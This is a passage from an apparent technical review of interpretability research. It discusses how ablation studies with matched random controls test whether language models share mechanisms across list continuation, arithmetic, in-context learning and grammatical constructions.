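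Overlap well above chance therefore doesn't establish a shared cause. The shared heads could still have a common function, though. The search had pruned most lesions until almost every remaining head was needed to produce the deficit, and leaving out a single head ended the deficit for 4,484 of 4,600 heads. A small subset of such a lesion would probably not produce the deficit even if it contained an important common part.

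The lesions also did general damage, even though the deficits looked specific on the prompt used to find them. On other prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of speech in only 1 of the 184 answers that the classifier scored. Every lesion of the Llama-2 models reduced accuracy on four-option world-history questions from about 70% to between 20% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

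### Unrelated tasks of equal difficulty

A family test needs unrelated tasks that the intact model performs about as well as it continues lists, so that general damage would visibly lower its accuracy. In Li and Subramani's experiment, the instruction-trained Gemma model evaluated only 57% of logical expressions correctly, when guessing gives 50%. General damage could lower that score to chance and the task would still appear almost unaffected. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only problems for which the model answered both the original and the altered version correctly. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 85% across their domains.

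The tasks should have similar margins as well as similar accuracy. When accuracy is near chance, log-probabilities can still show harm. The aphasia study used log-probabilities for exam questions because several of its older models could barely answer any.

The control tasks also must not need the proposed operation. Addition would be a poor control for an "add one" step, since the model might use one general step for both. Closing a bracket, recalling a fact and repeating the last item of a list are better choices. Writing some of these controls as comma-separated lists helps distinguish damage to the model's handling of lists from damage to the family.

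If *F* is the family and *U* the set of unrelated tasks, a simple measure of how selective an ablation of components *S* is would be

G(S) = average damage to *F* − average damage to *U*

The experimenter should also report the smallest damage to any member of the family, since damage to weekdays and months could produce a high average even if numbers are unharmed.

### What a random set has to match

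G(S) needs a baseline, because some sets of components will harm lists more than brackets by chance. The baseline is usually a set of random components matched for size and type, and even this comparison can change the interpretation. Li and Subramani give an example from OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP blocks. In late training checkpoints, removing a large circuit for the colour question lowered accuracy from between 93% and 98% to between 28% and 30%. Removing random components of the same number and types lowered it to between 38% and 63%, which is roughly half of the circuit's loss or more. For a smaller circuit, removing the random set did as much damage as removing the circuit.

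Matching the controls on activity matters especially for SAE latents, because ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Of the 425,984 latents in Li and Subramani's test, only about 10,700 to 31,100 differed between a prompt and its altered copy. Their circuits averaged 226 latents, and a random set of that size drawn from all the latents would contain only around 6 to 16 that differed for any one prompt. Li and Subramani reduced this problem by drawing their random latents from those that differed on at least one training example. A stricter control would use latents that are active as often, and as strongly, on the family's prompts as the suspected ones.

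*Disruption* is the general harm that an ablation does to the model. The rise in cross-entropy on ordinary text is a convenient measure. The experimenter shouldn't match the sets on damage to the family itself, because that is the outcome under test. (The matched wrong sets in conditional co-ablation could match damage to the task because they tested which backups would respond.)

Suppose three heads are the suspected "add one" step. The experimenter draws a few thousand random sets of three other heads from the same layers. She keeps 99 sets whose ablation changes the residual stream on list prompts, and raises cross-entropy on ordinary text, by about as much as ablating the suspected heads does. The following results are invented.

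| Ablated heads | Rise in cross-entropy | Weekdays | Months | Numbers | Unrelated tasks | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected three | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Random, same number and layers (average) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random, same activity and disruption too (average) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The last row is the fair comparison because the matched sets harm the model as a whole as much as the suspected heads do, but they spread the harm evenly over lists and other tasks. If none of the 99 matched sets has a G as high as 0.62, the suspected heads rank first among the 100 sets. A set no different from the others would rank first with a probability of only 1%. With 16 control sets, the smallest probability the test could give would be 1 in 17, about 6%.

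Good matches may not exist if the suspected mechanism includes most of a model's MLP blocks, as the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B does. The experimenter then has to test smaller pieces of the mechanism.

### Is the model still fluent?

Wrong answers can help distinguish the loss of a shared mechanism from general damage. A model that has lost only its "add one" step should still respond to "Monday, Tuesday," with a weekday, perhaps "Tuesday" again. If it produces an unrelated word or a string of punctuation, the ablation has probably damaged much more than that step. The experimenter can count the answers of the right kind, correct or not, and read some longer continuations.

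Han and colleagues did a version of this check. Removing neurons for language tasks caused grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. They describe the check as qualitative, so it mainly supports the accuracy figures.

Fluent output doesn't rule out every kind of general damage. A model that has lost an attention head that retrieves items from the prompt might still write good sentences but fail at lists, indirect object identification (IOI) and sums. Detecting this damage requires the unrelated tasks.

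### Does the whole family recover?

Restoring the removed activity can provide further evidence, but undoing an ablation only brings back the original model. A more useful experiment is to damage the model somewhere else and restore only the suspected mechanism.

Suppose ablating an early component harms lists, brackets and factual recall, and the experimenter thinks it harms lists by depriving the "add one" step of its input. To test this, the experimenter ablates the component and restores the "add one" step's output to its value in the intact model. If the explanation is right, weekdays, months and numbers should all recover, while brackets and factual recall should stay impaired. Restoring the outputs of matched random components should help the lists much less.

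Recovering the weekdays alone would be weak evidence, because the restored output may contain the word "Wednesday". Using the output from "January, February,", where the next item is also the third, avoids this problem.

For each member, the share of the loss that returns is

recovery = (restored score − ablated score) / (clean score − ablated score)

If a margin falls from 5.0 to 1.0 and returns to 4.2, the recovery is 0.8, because 3.2 of the lost 4.0 came back. Recoveries near 0.8 for weekdays and months but 0.1 for numbers would mean that the restored part does not supply what the model needs for numbers, even if all three failed together.

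The recovery score has to measure right answers, because a particular error can also disappear when the output becomes scrambled. In the aphasia study, restoring all the heads of a lesion while the model read the prompt and removing them again while it wrote ended the type of speech the lesion was meant to produce in 53 of 54 lesions. But removing a random direction from the model's activations ended it in 50 or 51, mostly by turning the answer into scrambled text. Restoring a single head often ended it too, and the classifier labelled 80% of those answers as scrambled.

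Counting correct answers separated these interventions much better. On a test of 15 short questions, 41 lesions had each reduced the number of correct answers by at least two. Restoring all the heads recovered at least half of the lost answers for 39 of these lesions, while restoring the best single head of those tried recovered at least half for only 10.

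## What have such tests found for counting, arithmetic and learning from examples?

The damage tables for weekdays, months and numbers were invented, but since 2023 researchers have ablated the parts of real language models that continue lists, calculate sums and pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Although none of them filled in a complete damage table with matched controls, several tested some of its predictions.

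### Successor heads

In 2023, Gould and colleagues looked for attention heads that turn any item of an ordered list into the next one. They used eight lists: the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months and letters. They scored each head from the model's weights alone. For a token *t*, they took its starting vector W_E(*t*), passed it through the first MLP block, applied the head's matrix W_OV, and converted the result into token scores:

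scores(*t*) = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E(*t*))

An attention head passes the test for "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. Its successor score is the share of all list items for which it passes, and a head that passes for more than half of them counts as a *successor head*. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head's successor score was eight times that of the next best. GPT-2 Large had no successor heads.

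A high score alone is weak evidence that one head serves the whole family, because about two thirds of the items are numbers and a head could score high by handling only those. Roman numerals are a better test because the researchers left them out of the eight lists. The best heads in all the Pythia models they tried also scored high on Roman numerals, but the original Llama-7B did poorly.

#### A common code for place

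A head that continues several lists could still store a separate entry for each item. Gould and colleagues therefore examined what the head reads. They proposed that the first MLP block represents item *i* of list *s* as a sum of two vectors, one for the place and one for the list:

representation(*i*, *s*) ≈ **v**_i + **v**_s

One trained linear map extracts a token's place in its list, and another extracts which list the token belongs to. Combining the place of "February" with the list of "Monday", for example, should give "Tuesday". On pairs of tokens kept out of training, the combination always decoded to the right token. It also worked for the places of Roman numerals, except for I, V and X, which are also letters.

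The successor head handled these combinations less well. It produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. Some of its wrong answers had the right place but came from the wrong list, such as "Third" where the answer was "Wednesday". The researchers suspect that their map for place also picks up some information about the list. So there is good evidence for a shared code for place, but weaker evidence for a fully general step that adds one to it.

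Part of this code is a set of directions for the last digit. A sparse autoencoder found latents shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 23 and 93. A linear classifier trained to read the last digit, using only numbers, also gave the correct position for 94 of 102 items from other lists (counting positions past ten by their last digit). When the researchers replaced the direction for 5 with the direction for 7 in "fifth", the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53% for months.

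The edits failed for days and letters, and the classifier was wrong about three of the seven days. The model may encode days in another way, such as the circular representation of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in other models. If so, the family is smaller than the eight lists suggest.

#### Removing the head in ordinary text

Gould and colleagues ablated Pythia-1.4B's successor head on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution with its mean over the same passages and measured how much worse the prediction became. Tokens that continued a sequence accounted for 38% of the total harm. This share was 33% when they used resampling instead of the mean. When they let later layers respond to the ablation, it was 27% with the mean and 30% with resampling.

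Much of the remaining harm was to other predictions, including acronyms, words copied from earlier in the text, and numbers that only had to be larger than an earlier one. In a damage table, this head's row would have high entries for both lists and acronyms. Completing an acronym has little to do with adding one, so the head probably performs unrelated computations, and removing the whole head removes more than the successor step.

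The researchers also collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, such as one with the ninth item followed by the start of the tenth. In all 64, removing this head's direct contribution lowered the right answer's logit more than removing any other head's did. They describe the head as necessary for the task, but the comparison shows only that its direct contribution was the largest. The model might still have given the right number without it.

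### Numerals, number words and months in GPT-2

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez measured separately how much ablation damaged GPT-2 small's ability to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Each prompt had four consecutive items among ordinary words, as in "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March." The score was the logit of the next item in the sequence minus the logit of the last item in the prompt.

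They replaced an ablated component's output with its average over prompts that had the same wording but listed the items in random order. This is close to the unordered lists recommended earlier for testing an "add one" step. The model could still detect that the prompt contained months, but not that they were in order.

For each list, the researchers ablated components one at a time and left each one out if the model kept at least 80% of its score. The remaining components formed that list's circuit. Three attention heads seemed to have related functions in all three circuits. Head 4.4 (the fourth head of layer 4, counting from zero) attends from one item to earlier ones in order. Head 7.11 attends to recent items, and head 9.1 attends mostly to the last one.

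The table shows how much removing each head lowers the score. Each head's first row is for the otherwise intact model, and its second is for a model in which the researchers had already ablated everything outside the circuit.

| Head removed | Rest of the model | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Intact | 13% | 52% | 54% |
| 4.4 | Circuit only | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Intact | 47% | 62% | 47% |
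| 7.11 | Circuit only | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Intact | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| 9.1 | Circuit only | 35% | 28% | 43% |

In the intact model, head 9.1 seems to matter for months and number words but hardly at all for numerals. Without the parts outside the circuit, it matters for all three. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 small has backup paths for numerals, which is plausible because numeral sequences are common in text. This is an example of uneven repair making a shared component look specific to some members of the family.

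#### What head 9.1 writes

They also computed a successor score for each head. Unlike Gould and colleagues, they counted a result as correct if the next item was among the five highest-scoring tokens in the whole vocabulary. Head 9.1 scored 87% on numerals and 91% on number words, while the average head scored about 3% on each.

Given "August", this head's top tokens include "eighth" and "ninth". It outputs the next ordinal for 31% of months, and no other head in the model does so for any month. It does not output the next month, but the model loses 44% of its score on months when the head is removed.

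One explanation is that the head writes a position in the year, which a later component converts into a month. That would be the mixed case. Another is that the head lowers the logit of the last month in the prompt, which would raise the score without producing the next month. Measuring the two months' logits separately could distinguish these explanations.

The later component could be the MLP block in layer 9. Removing it from the intact model lowered the score by 71% for numerals and by 84% for each of the other lists. The researchers also converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The top token changed from the last item in the prompt before this block to the next item in the sequence after it in over 99% of numeral prompts, 91% of number-word prompts and 97% of month prompts. They conclude that the block contributes more to the answer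 than head 9.1, which may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup. Without a measure of the harm to unrelated tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the block's effect is specific to sequences.

#### Exchanging the circuits

Another test kept one list's circuit, ablated everything else by resampling, and measured the score on each list. An IOI circuit served as a control.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
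|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

If the three lists used exactly the same mechanism, all nine scores in the first three rows should be about equally high. If they used separate mechanisms, a circuit should do no better on another list than the IOI circuit does. The results fall between these two cases. The number-word circuit works on all three lists and contains nearly all of the numeral circuit, while the months circuit works poorly on numbers.

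Some of these differences may come from the search, which stops at 80% and leaves out any backup that isn't needed for one list, even if it is needed for another. The results of tests that keep a circuit also depend heavily on the replacement, as the IOI results showed. The table is still good evidence for partial sharing, because every list's circuit clearly did better than the control on the other two lists.

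#### Larger models

In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues set circuits of 80 to 90 attention heads to zero. Removing any one list's circuit made the model fail on at least 96% of number sequences that go up by one and at least 98% of two-digit additions. When they removed 100 random heads instead, it failed on only 3% of the sequences and 33% of the additions.

They take this as a sign that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. General damage could explain it equally well, because the random sets did not match the circuits in disruption and the main tests included no unrelated task. One of the model's wrong answers does suggest that it lost something more specific, the order of the months. When asked to list the months after losing the months circuit, the model still produced numbered months, but it repeated February and skipped from May to August.

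*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) makes the need for controls clearer. Xu tested three models, each using about a billion parameters at a time, on 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. In each model, Xu chose five attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with means, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from doing the same to ten random sets of heads in the same layers.

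| Model | Loss from the chosen heads (points) | Average loss from random heads (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 | 30 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 | 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 | 21 | 32 |

Removing the chosen heads caused a loss of 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layer caused a loss of 58, so the larger loss is not decisive. In OLMo the chosen heads were in the first layer, where the model processes the tokens themselves, and removing almost anything there does harm. Xu did not select heads by successor score, so the result does not contradict Gould and colleagues. The result also combines the four kinds of list, so it cannot show whether they share a mechanism.

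The best recent evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Feucht and colleagues, who transferred activity from month questions to plain sums in Llama-3.1-8B. This is more direct than showing that one ablation impairs several tasks.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

An addition step used for both months and plain sums need not be compact. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. Llama 3 8B still answered correctly when the researchers kept about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these blocks and replaced the others with their mean activations over arithmetic prompts.

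They then tried to match each neuron to a rule, such as the first number being even or the result lying in some range. For every pair of numbers, they multiplied the neuron's activity by how strongly its output favoured the right answer. They assigned the neuron to a rule if the prompts with the highest products overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that the rule covers. A neuron could be assigned to several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operator were assigned to at least one.

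#### Removing rules that apply and rules that do not

The two ablation experiments used the rules as rows. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons of one rule to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. The intact model answered all of these prompts correctly. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. For most rules, it fell less on the other prompts.

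In the second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove based on the prompt. For "226 − 68 =", the rules that apply include "the first number is even" and "the result is between 150 and 180". In models of all sizes, removing neurons that belong to applicable rules caused much more damage than removing the same number of neurons that belong to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that belong to applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

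This control is stricter than a random set of neurons. Both groups matter for arithmetic, so general damage to arithmetic cannot explain the difference. The second experiment also explains why the losses in the first were only partial, since the first left the other rules for each prompt in place.

This comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers assigned neurons to a rule partly for pushing towards the right answer on the prompts that rule covers. Removing those neurons was therefore very likely to hurt performance on those prompts, although the result does confirm that the assignments are causally meaningful. The size of the loss is more informative. If a single general procedure computed every answer through these neurons, and each neuron took part in every sum, removing a rule's neurons should have harmed performance on covered and uncovered prompts about equally.

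Narrow rules can also add up to something systematic. For example, a result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178, and one more rule could determine which. Whether such a combination counts as an "algorithm" depends partly on the definition. Nikankin and colleagues think it does not, pointing out that the model makes mistakes a proper algorithm would avoid. More neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they promoted the right answer slightly less.

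#### Shared between operations, digits and formats

Addition and subtraction could use the same rules or different ones, whatever the total number of rules. About 45% of the neurons important for each operator were important only for that operator. The rest were also important for at least one other, which makes sense for a rule such as "the first number is even" because it is useful for several operations.

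*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) revises this account by grouping the neurons of Llama 3 8B by the digit they help produce. The units, tens and hundreds digits have separate circuits. For example, one neuron responds when the second number's units digit is 2, and another when the first number's tens digit is 0. Among the 50 highest-ranked neurons in each of three layers, addition and subtraction had 12–36% in common for the units, 10–18% for the hundreds, and at most 8% for the tens. The rules are therefore more organized than the 2024 results suggested, but they are organized by digit and only partly by operation.

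Finding the same neurons in two tasks is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than showing that removing them impairs both, so a fuller test would remove the units neurons found for addition and measure subtraction. The family of features could also extend across formats, since the same sum can appear in symbols, words or code. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons are used for all three. It also summarises earlier ablations of arithmetic neurons, which greatly reduced arithmetic performance but affected many other abilities comparatively little, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the arithmetic losses.

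### Learning a task from examples

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. After "hot, cold; tall, short; early," a model may answer "late" without being told to produce opposites. Producing opposites, translating and classifying form a family of such tasks, and the question is whether the model uses one mechanism to learn them all.

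The older candidate is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt contained ten sequences of letters, labelled "Foo" if they repeated in a pattern such as "X H X H" and "Bar" otherwise, and the model had to label another. The researchers replaced the output of each of the strongest induction heads with its mean over ordinary English text, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers.

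Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which was right 91% of the time when intact. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered its accuracy to 60%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 86%. Removing the top 3% lowered it to 52%, close to guessing, compared with 80% for random heads. They also tried leaving the induction heads in place but blocking them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. Accuracy was then 65% with the top 1% blocked and 59% with the top 3%. They concluded that induction heads are essential for learning from examples.

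#### A rival kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, where they compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*. The combined output of function-vector heads represents the task. Adding this output to the model can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

They measured the two kinds separately. A head's induction score is the attention it pays, in a repeated sequence of random tokens, to whatever followed the current token the first time. For the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average:

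score = *f*(shuffled prompt, head set to its task average) − *f*(shuffled prompt)

Here *f* is the model's output for the right answer, so the score is high if the head alone can restore some of the missing task.

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 45 tasks. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and the other 19 to measure the damage from ablating them, a version of the held-out-member design.

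In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

#### Excluding the overlap

Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores can damage an ability that doesn't depend on copying. Suppose copying contributes nothing to a task, and only 20 of a model's 1,000 heads, all function-vector heads, matter for it. If the 200 heads with the highest induction scores include 12 of those 20, removing the 200 will destroy much of the model's ability to do the task.

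Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of heads in order of each score, replacing their outputs with means over the task prompts. Removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads, which did more harm than removing random heads. The difference in harm between function-vector and induction heads shrank as they removed more heads.

A second version of the ablation added an exclusion rule. It spared heads in the top 2% for function vectors when removing induction heads, and heads in the top 2% for induction when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

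The exclusion changes the conclusion about induction heads because it shows that the earlier damage came mostly from heads with both properties. It does not show which property was responsible. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the damage to function vectors, which fits the harm from removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction. But because the two scores are correlated, many of those heads probably still had fairly high induction scores.

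The selection method also favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head improves answers on tasks learned from examples, which is close to what the ablation measures, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. We would therefore expect ablating function-vector heads to have a larger effect. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but does not remove it. A fairer comparison might choose induction heads by their effect on copying, then match the two groups on how much ablating them disrupts the model in general.

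If a head kept by the exclusion rule has both properties, it may also act as a backup, taking over the copying when the purer induction heads are removed. Holding the mixed heads at their normal outputs while removing the purer ones would test this.

The later study's conclusion is harder to apply to Crosbie and Shutova's results. They did not exclude function-vector heads, so their whole-head ablations could have confused the effects of those heads with the effects of induction heads. But blocking only the induction pattern of attention also brought accuracy close to chance, which suggests that the pattern itself mattered. Labelling letter sequences "Foo" or "Bar" may depend more on matching earlier examples than the later study's word tasks do.

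#### Two measures of the same ability

Some of the disagreement came from what researchers measured. Earlier work on induction heads compared a model's loss early and late in a long text, on the assumption that a model that learns from context predicts later tokens better. Yin and Steinhardt calculated the difference as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. On this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

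The ablations show a rough double dissociation, in which function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from examples and induction heads matter more for using a long context. This is good evidence that the two abilities, which researchers had treated as one, rely on different components to different degrees.

Heads chosen on 26 tasks also mattered on 19 others, which suggests that tasks within this family share a mechanism. However, the main results average over those 19 tasks, so a few with large losses could account for much of the effect. Even if the losses are widespread, the heads may only carry a description of the task to where the model needs it, while other components produce the opposite word or the translation. This would be the mixed case again, with a shared mechanism for carrying the description and separate processing for each task.

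The boundaries between kinds of head also vary between models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, which let a model translate a list of words instead of repeating it. The researchers replaced the outputs of each kind with their averages over 1,024 documents from the Pile. Removing the token-copying heads largely spared tasks that depend on meaning, such as translation, in two Llama models and OLMo-2-7B, but damaged those tasks too in a Pythia model. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the concept-copying heads also harmed the copying of nonsense tokens.

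The paper suggests that the two kinds are partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Seven of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested belong to the Pythia family, so the correlation they had to control for might be weaker in models with more training.

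## What have such tests found for grammar?

Linguists have long argued that sentences that look quite different can follow the same grammatical rule. Their theories give experimenters dozens of possible family members, grouped before anyone looks inside a model, and many similar cases that don't belong. The list family lacked these advantages. Three of these groups have received most of the attention.

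*Agreement* makes one word match another in number or gender. In "The keys on the cabinet are rusty", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Determiners also agree with nouns ("these books"), and so do anaphors, words that refer back to someone already mentioned ("the girl saw herself").

In a *filler-gap dependency*, a word or phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", and the usual place for an object, after the verb, is empty (the gap). With "that" instead of "who", the sentence would need an object there, as in "I know that the man liked him".

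*Negative polarity items* are words such as "any" and "ever" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student has read any books" is fine, but "The student has read any books" is not.

Linguists are less sure that polarity items, such as "any", follow a single rule. An early theory held that they occur where a claim about a group also holds for every part of it. For example, if no student reads, then no tall student reads. But "any" also occurs in questions, which don't fit this description, and later theories gave different polarity items different requirements. It is therefore safer to predict a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies than for polarity items.

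### Units that respond to several kinds of agreement

The first ablations of this kind used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one word at a time. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that removed each of a network's 1,300 units in turn. Only two units mattered greatly for subject-verb agreement across an intervening noun, one when the subject was singular and the other when it was plural. Agreement over short distances survived because other units tracked the most recent noun's number. So even subject-verb agreement used more than one mechanism in this network.

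Because the network had so few units for long distances, Lakretz and colleagues predicted that it could not handle two long dependencies at once. For example, to process "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", it must hold both "boys" and "father" in memory. In an Italian network with similar units, performance on the inner verb of such sentences fell below chance. This interference is a different kind of evidence for sharing, since two dependencies that used separate units should not interfere with each other.

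*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared many more constructions in seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 grammatical phenomena in 12 categories. Each phenomenon has 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not.

In this study, a unit is one entry of the residual stream at the output of one layer. The researchers recorded each unit's absolute activation at the last token of every sentence. For each grammatical phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which came to between about 680 and 1,310 units, depending on the model. When they repeated the selection on two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units.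 With shuffled labels, the overlap was about 1%.

Sets for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. The greatest overlap, 86%, was between two tests of determiner-noun agreement. One test makes the sentence ungrammatical by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner, so the units probably don't just respond to a particular word.

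Another control weakens the case for a mechanism specific to agreement. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences to make the meaning odd but kept the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement. Some of the units shared across kinds of agreement may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

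#### What happened when they ablated the units

To test whether the units matter, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them using half of the sentence pairs. They then ablated the units and counted how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half of the pairs.

| Share of units ablated | Replacement | Accuracy lost, selected units (points) | Accuracy lost, random units (points) |
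|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Ablating the selected units always did more harm than ablating random ones, but with 5% of the units ablated, general damage accounts for most of the loss. The mean in the last row is a single average over all units in all layers, so it may be an unusual value for many of them. The results also varied between models. With 1% of units set to zero, Gemma lost 20.9 points and DeepSeek lost 0.8.

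The main gap for the shared-mechanism hypothesis is that the researchers tested the effect of ablating each set of units only on the phenomenon it came from. It therefore remains unknown whether removing the units for subject-verb agreement also impairs reflexive agreement ("herself") and determiner-noun agreement ("these books"). The researchers describe their analyses as "primarily correlational" and call for further interventions on the shared units.

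### An intervention learned on one construction

Another test of sharing is to learn an intervention that controls one construction, then check whether it also controls another. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies this test to seven constructions, including embedded questions ("I wonder what the lion ate"), clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate"), relative clauses and direct questions.

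They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a direction in the residual stream that carries a chosen distinction. Suppose the model reads "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him", and separately "I know who the man liked", which can end there. Let **b** be the stream at some layer and word in the first sentence, and **s** the stream at the same place in the second. The intervention replaces **b** with

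**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

where **a** is a direction of length 1. Only the part of **b** along **a** changes, to the value it has in the second sentence. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts **a** until the model continues the first sentence as if it were the second, with a full stop.

The score measures how far the intervention moves the odds between the two continuations. If "him" is nine times as likely as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is four times as likely as "him" afterwards, the odds move by a factor of 36. The score is the logarithm of this factor, about 3.6.

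In the most relevant experiment, Boguraev and colleagues used the held-out-member design, training a direction on six filler-gap constructions and testing it on the seventh. One control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. The other had the same possible continuations as the filler-gap sentences, but the correct continuation depended on whether the verb takes an object ("liked") or not ("ran"). In Pythia 1.4B, the directions worked significantly better on held-out constructions than on either control at every word position they tested in one-clause sentences.

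But the sharing was uneven. Even within a single construction, directions transferred less well between "who" and "what" sentences than within each type. Directions also transferred better into some constructions than out of them. Those learned on other constructions had a large effect on pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was..."), while those learned on relative clauses had little effect on other constructions. If all seven constructions used a single code, we would expect roughly equal transfer both ways. Directions learned on one-clause sentences also lost much of their effect at the first verb of two-clause sentences, then partly recovered it by the second verb, where the gap could occur.

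### Seven constructions and three heads

Two constructions could use entirely different attention heads and still produce the same direction in the residual stream, so a shared direction does not show that they share components. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raise this objection in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* and look for the components themselves.

They used *activation patching*, which replaces a component's whole output with its output on a paired sentence and requires no training. They tested the same seven kinds of filler-gap construction and eight contexts for polarity items, including negation, questions, conditionals and superlatives. The control task was to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". This task also requires the model to carry information from an early word to a later one, but the link depends on knowledge rather than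 grammar.

In Pythia 1B, the important components were much the same for all seven filler-gap constructions. MLP blocks in early layers process the filler, a few attention heads in the middle layers carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out in every construction and on 20 natural sentences. Two larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a common pattern across constructions, but with different heads.

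The capital-city control gave a different pattern, so these heads don't simply carry whatever information is used at the last word. But the constructions may share only the step that delivers an input. Earlier MLP blocks could identify "who" as a filler, and they are large enough to hold separate entries for each construction.

The components that mattered for polarity items varied with the context. With negation, some of the contributing attention was in earlier layers than in other contexts, and conditionals and superlatives depended most on different heads and MLP blocks. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that polarity items need a mixture of grammar and meaning that differs between contexts. This fits the linguists' doubts about a single rule, although this method would also have difficulty detecting a shared mechanism if many heads each contributed a little to it.

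#### Turning the heads up

The researchers then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor on most filler-gap phenomena where it was not already near its maximum. These included sentences with a gap in the subject position, although the researchers had found the heads using only sentences with missing objects.

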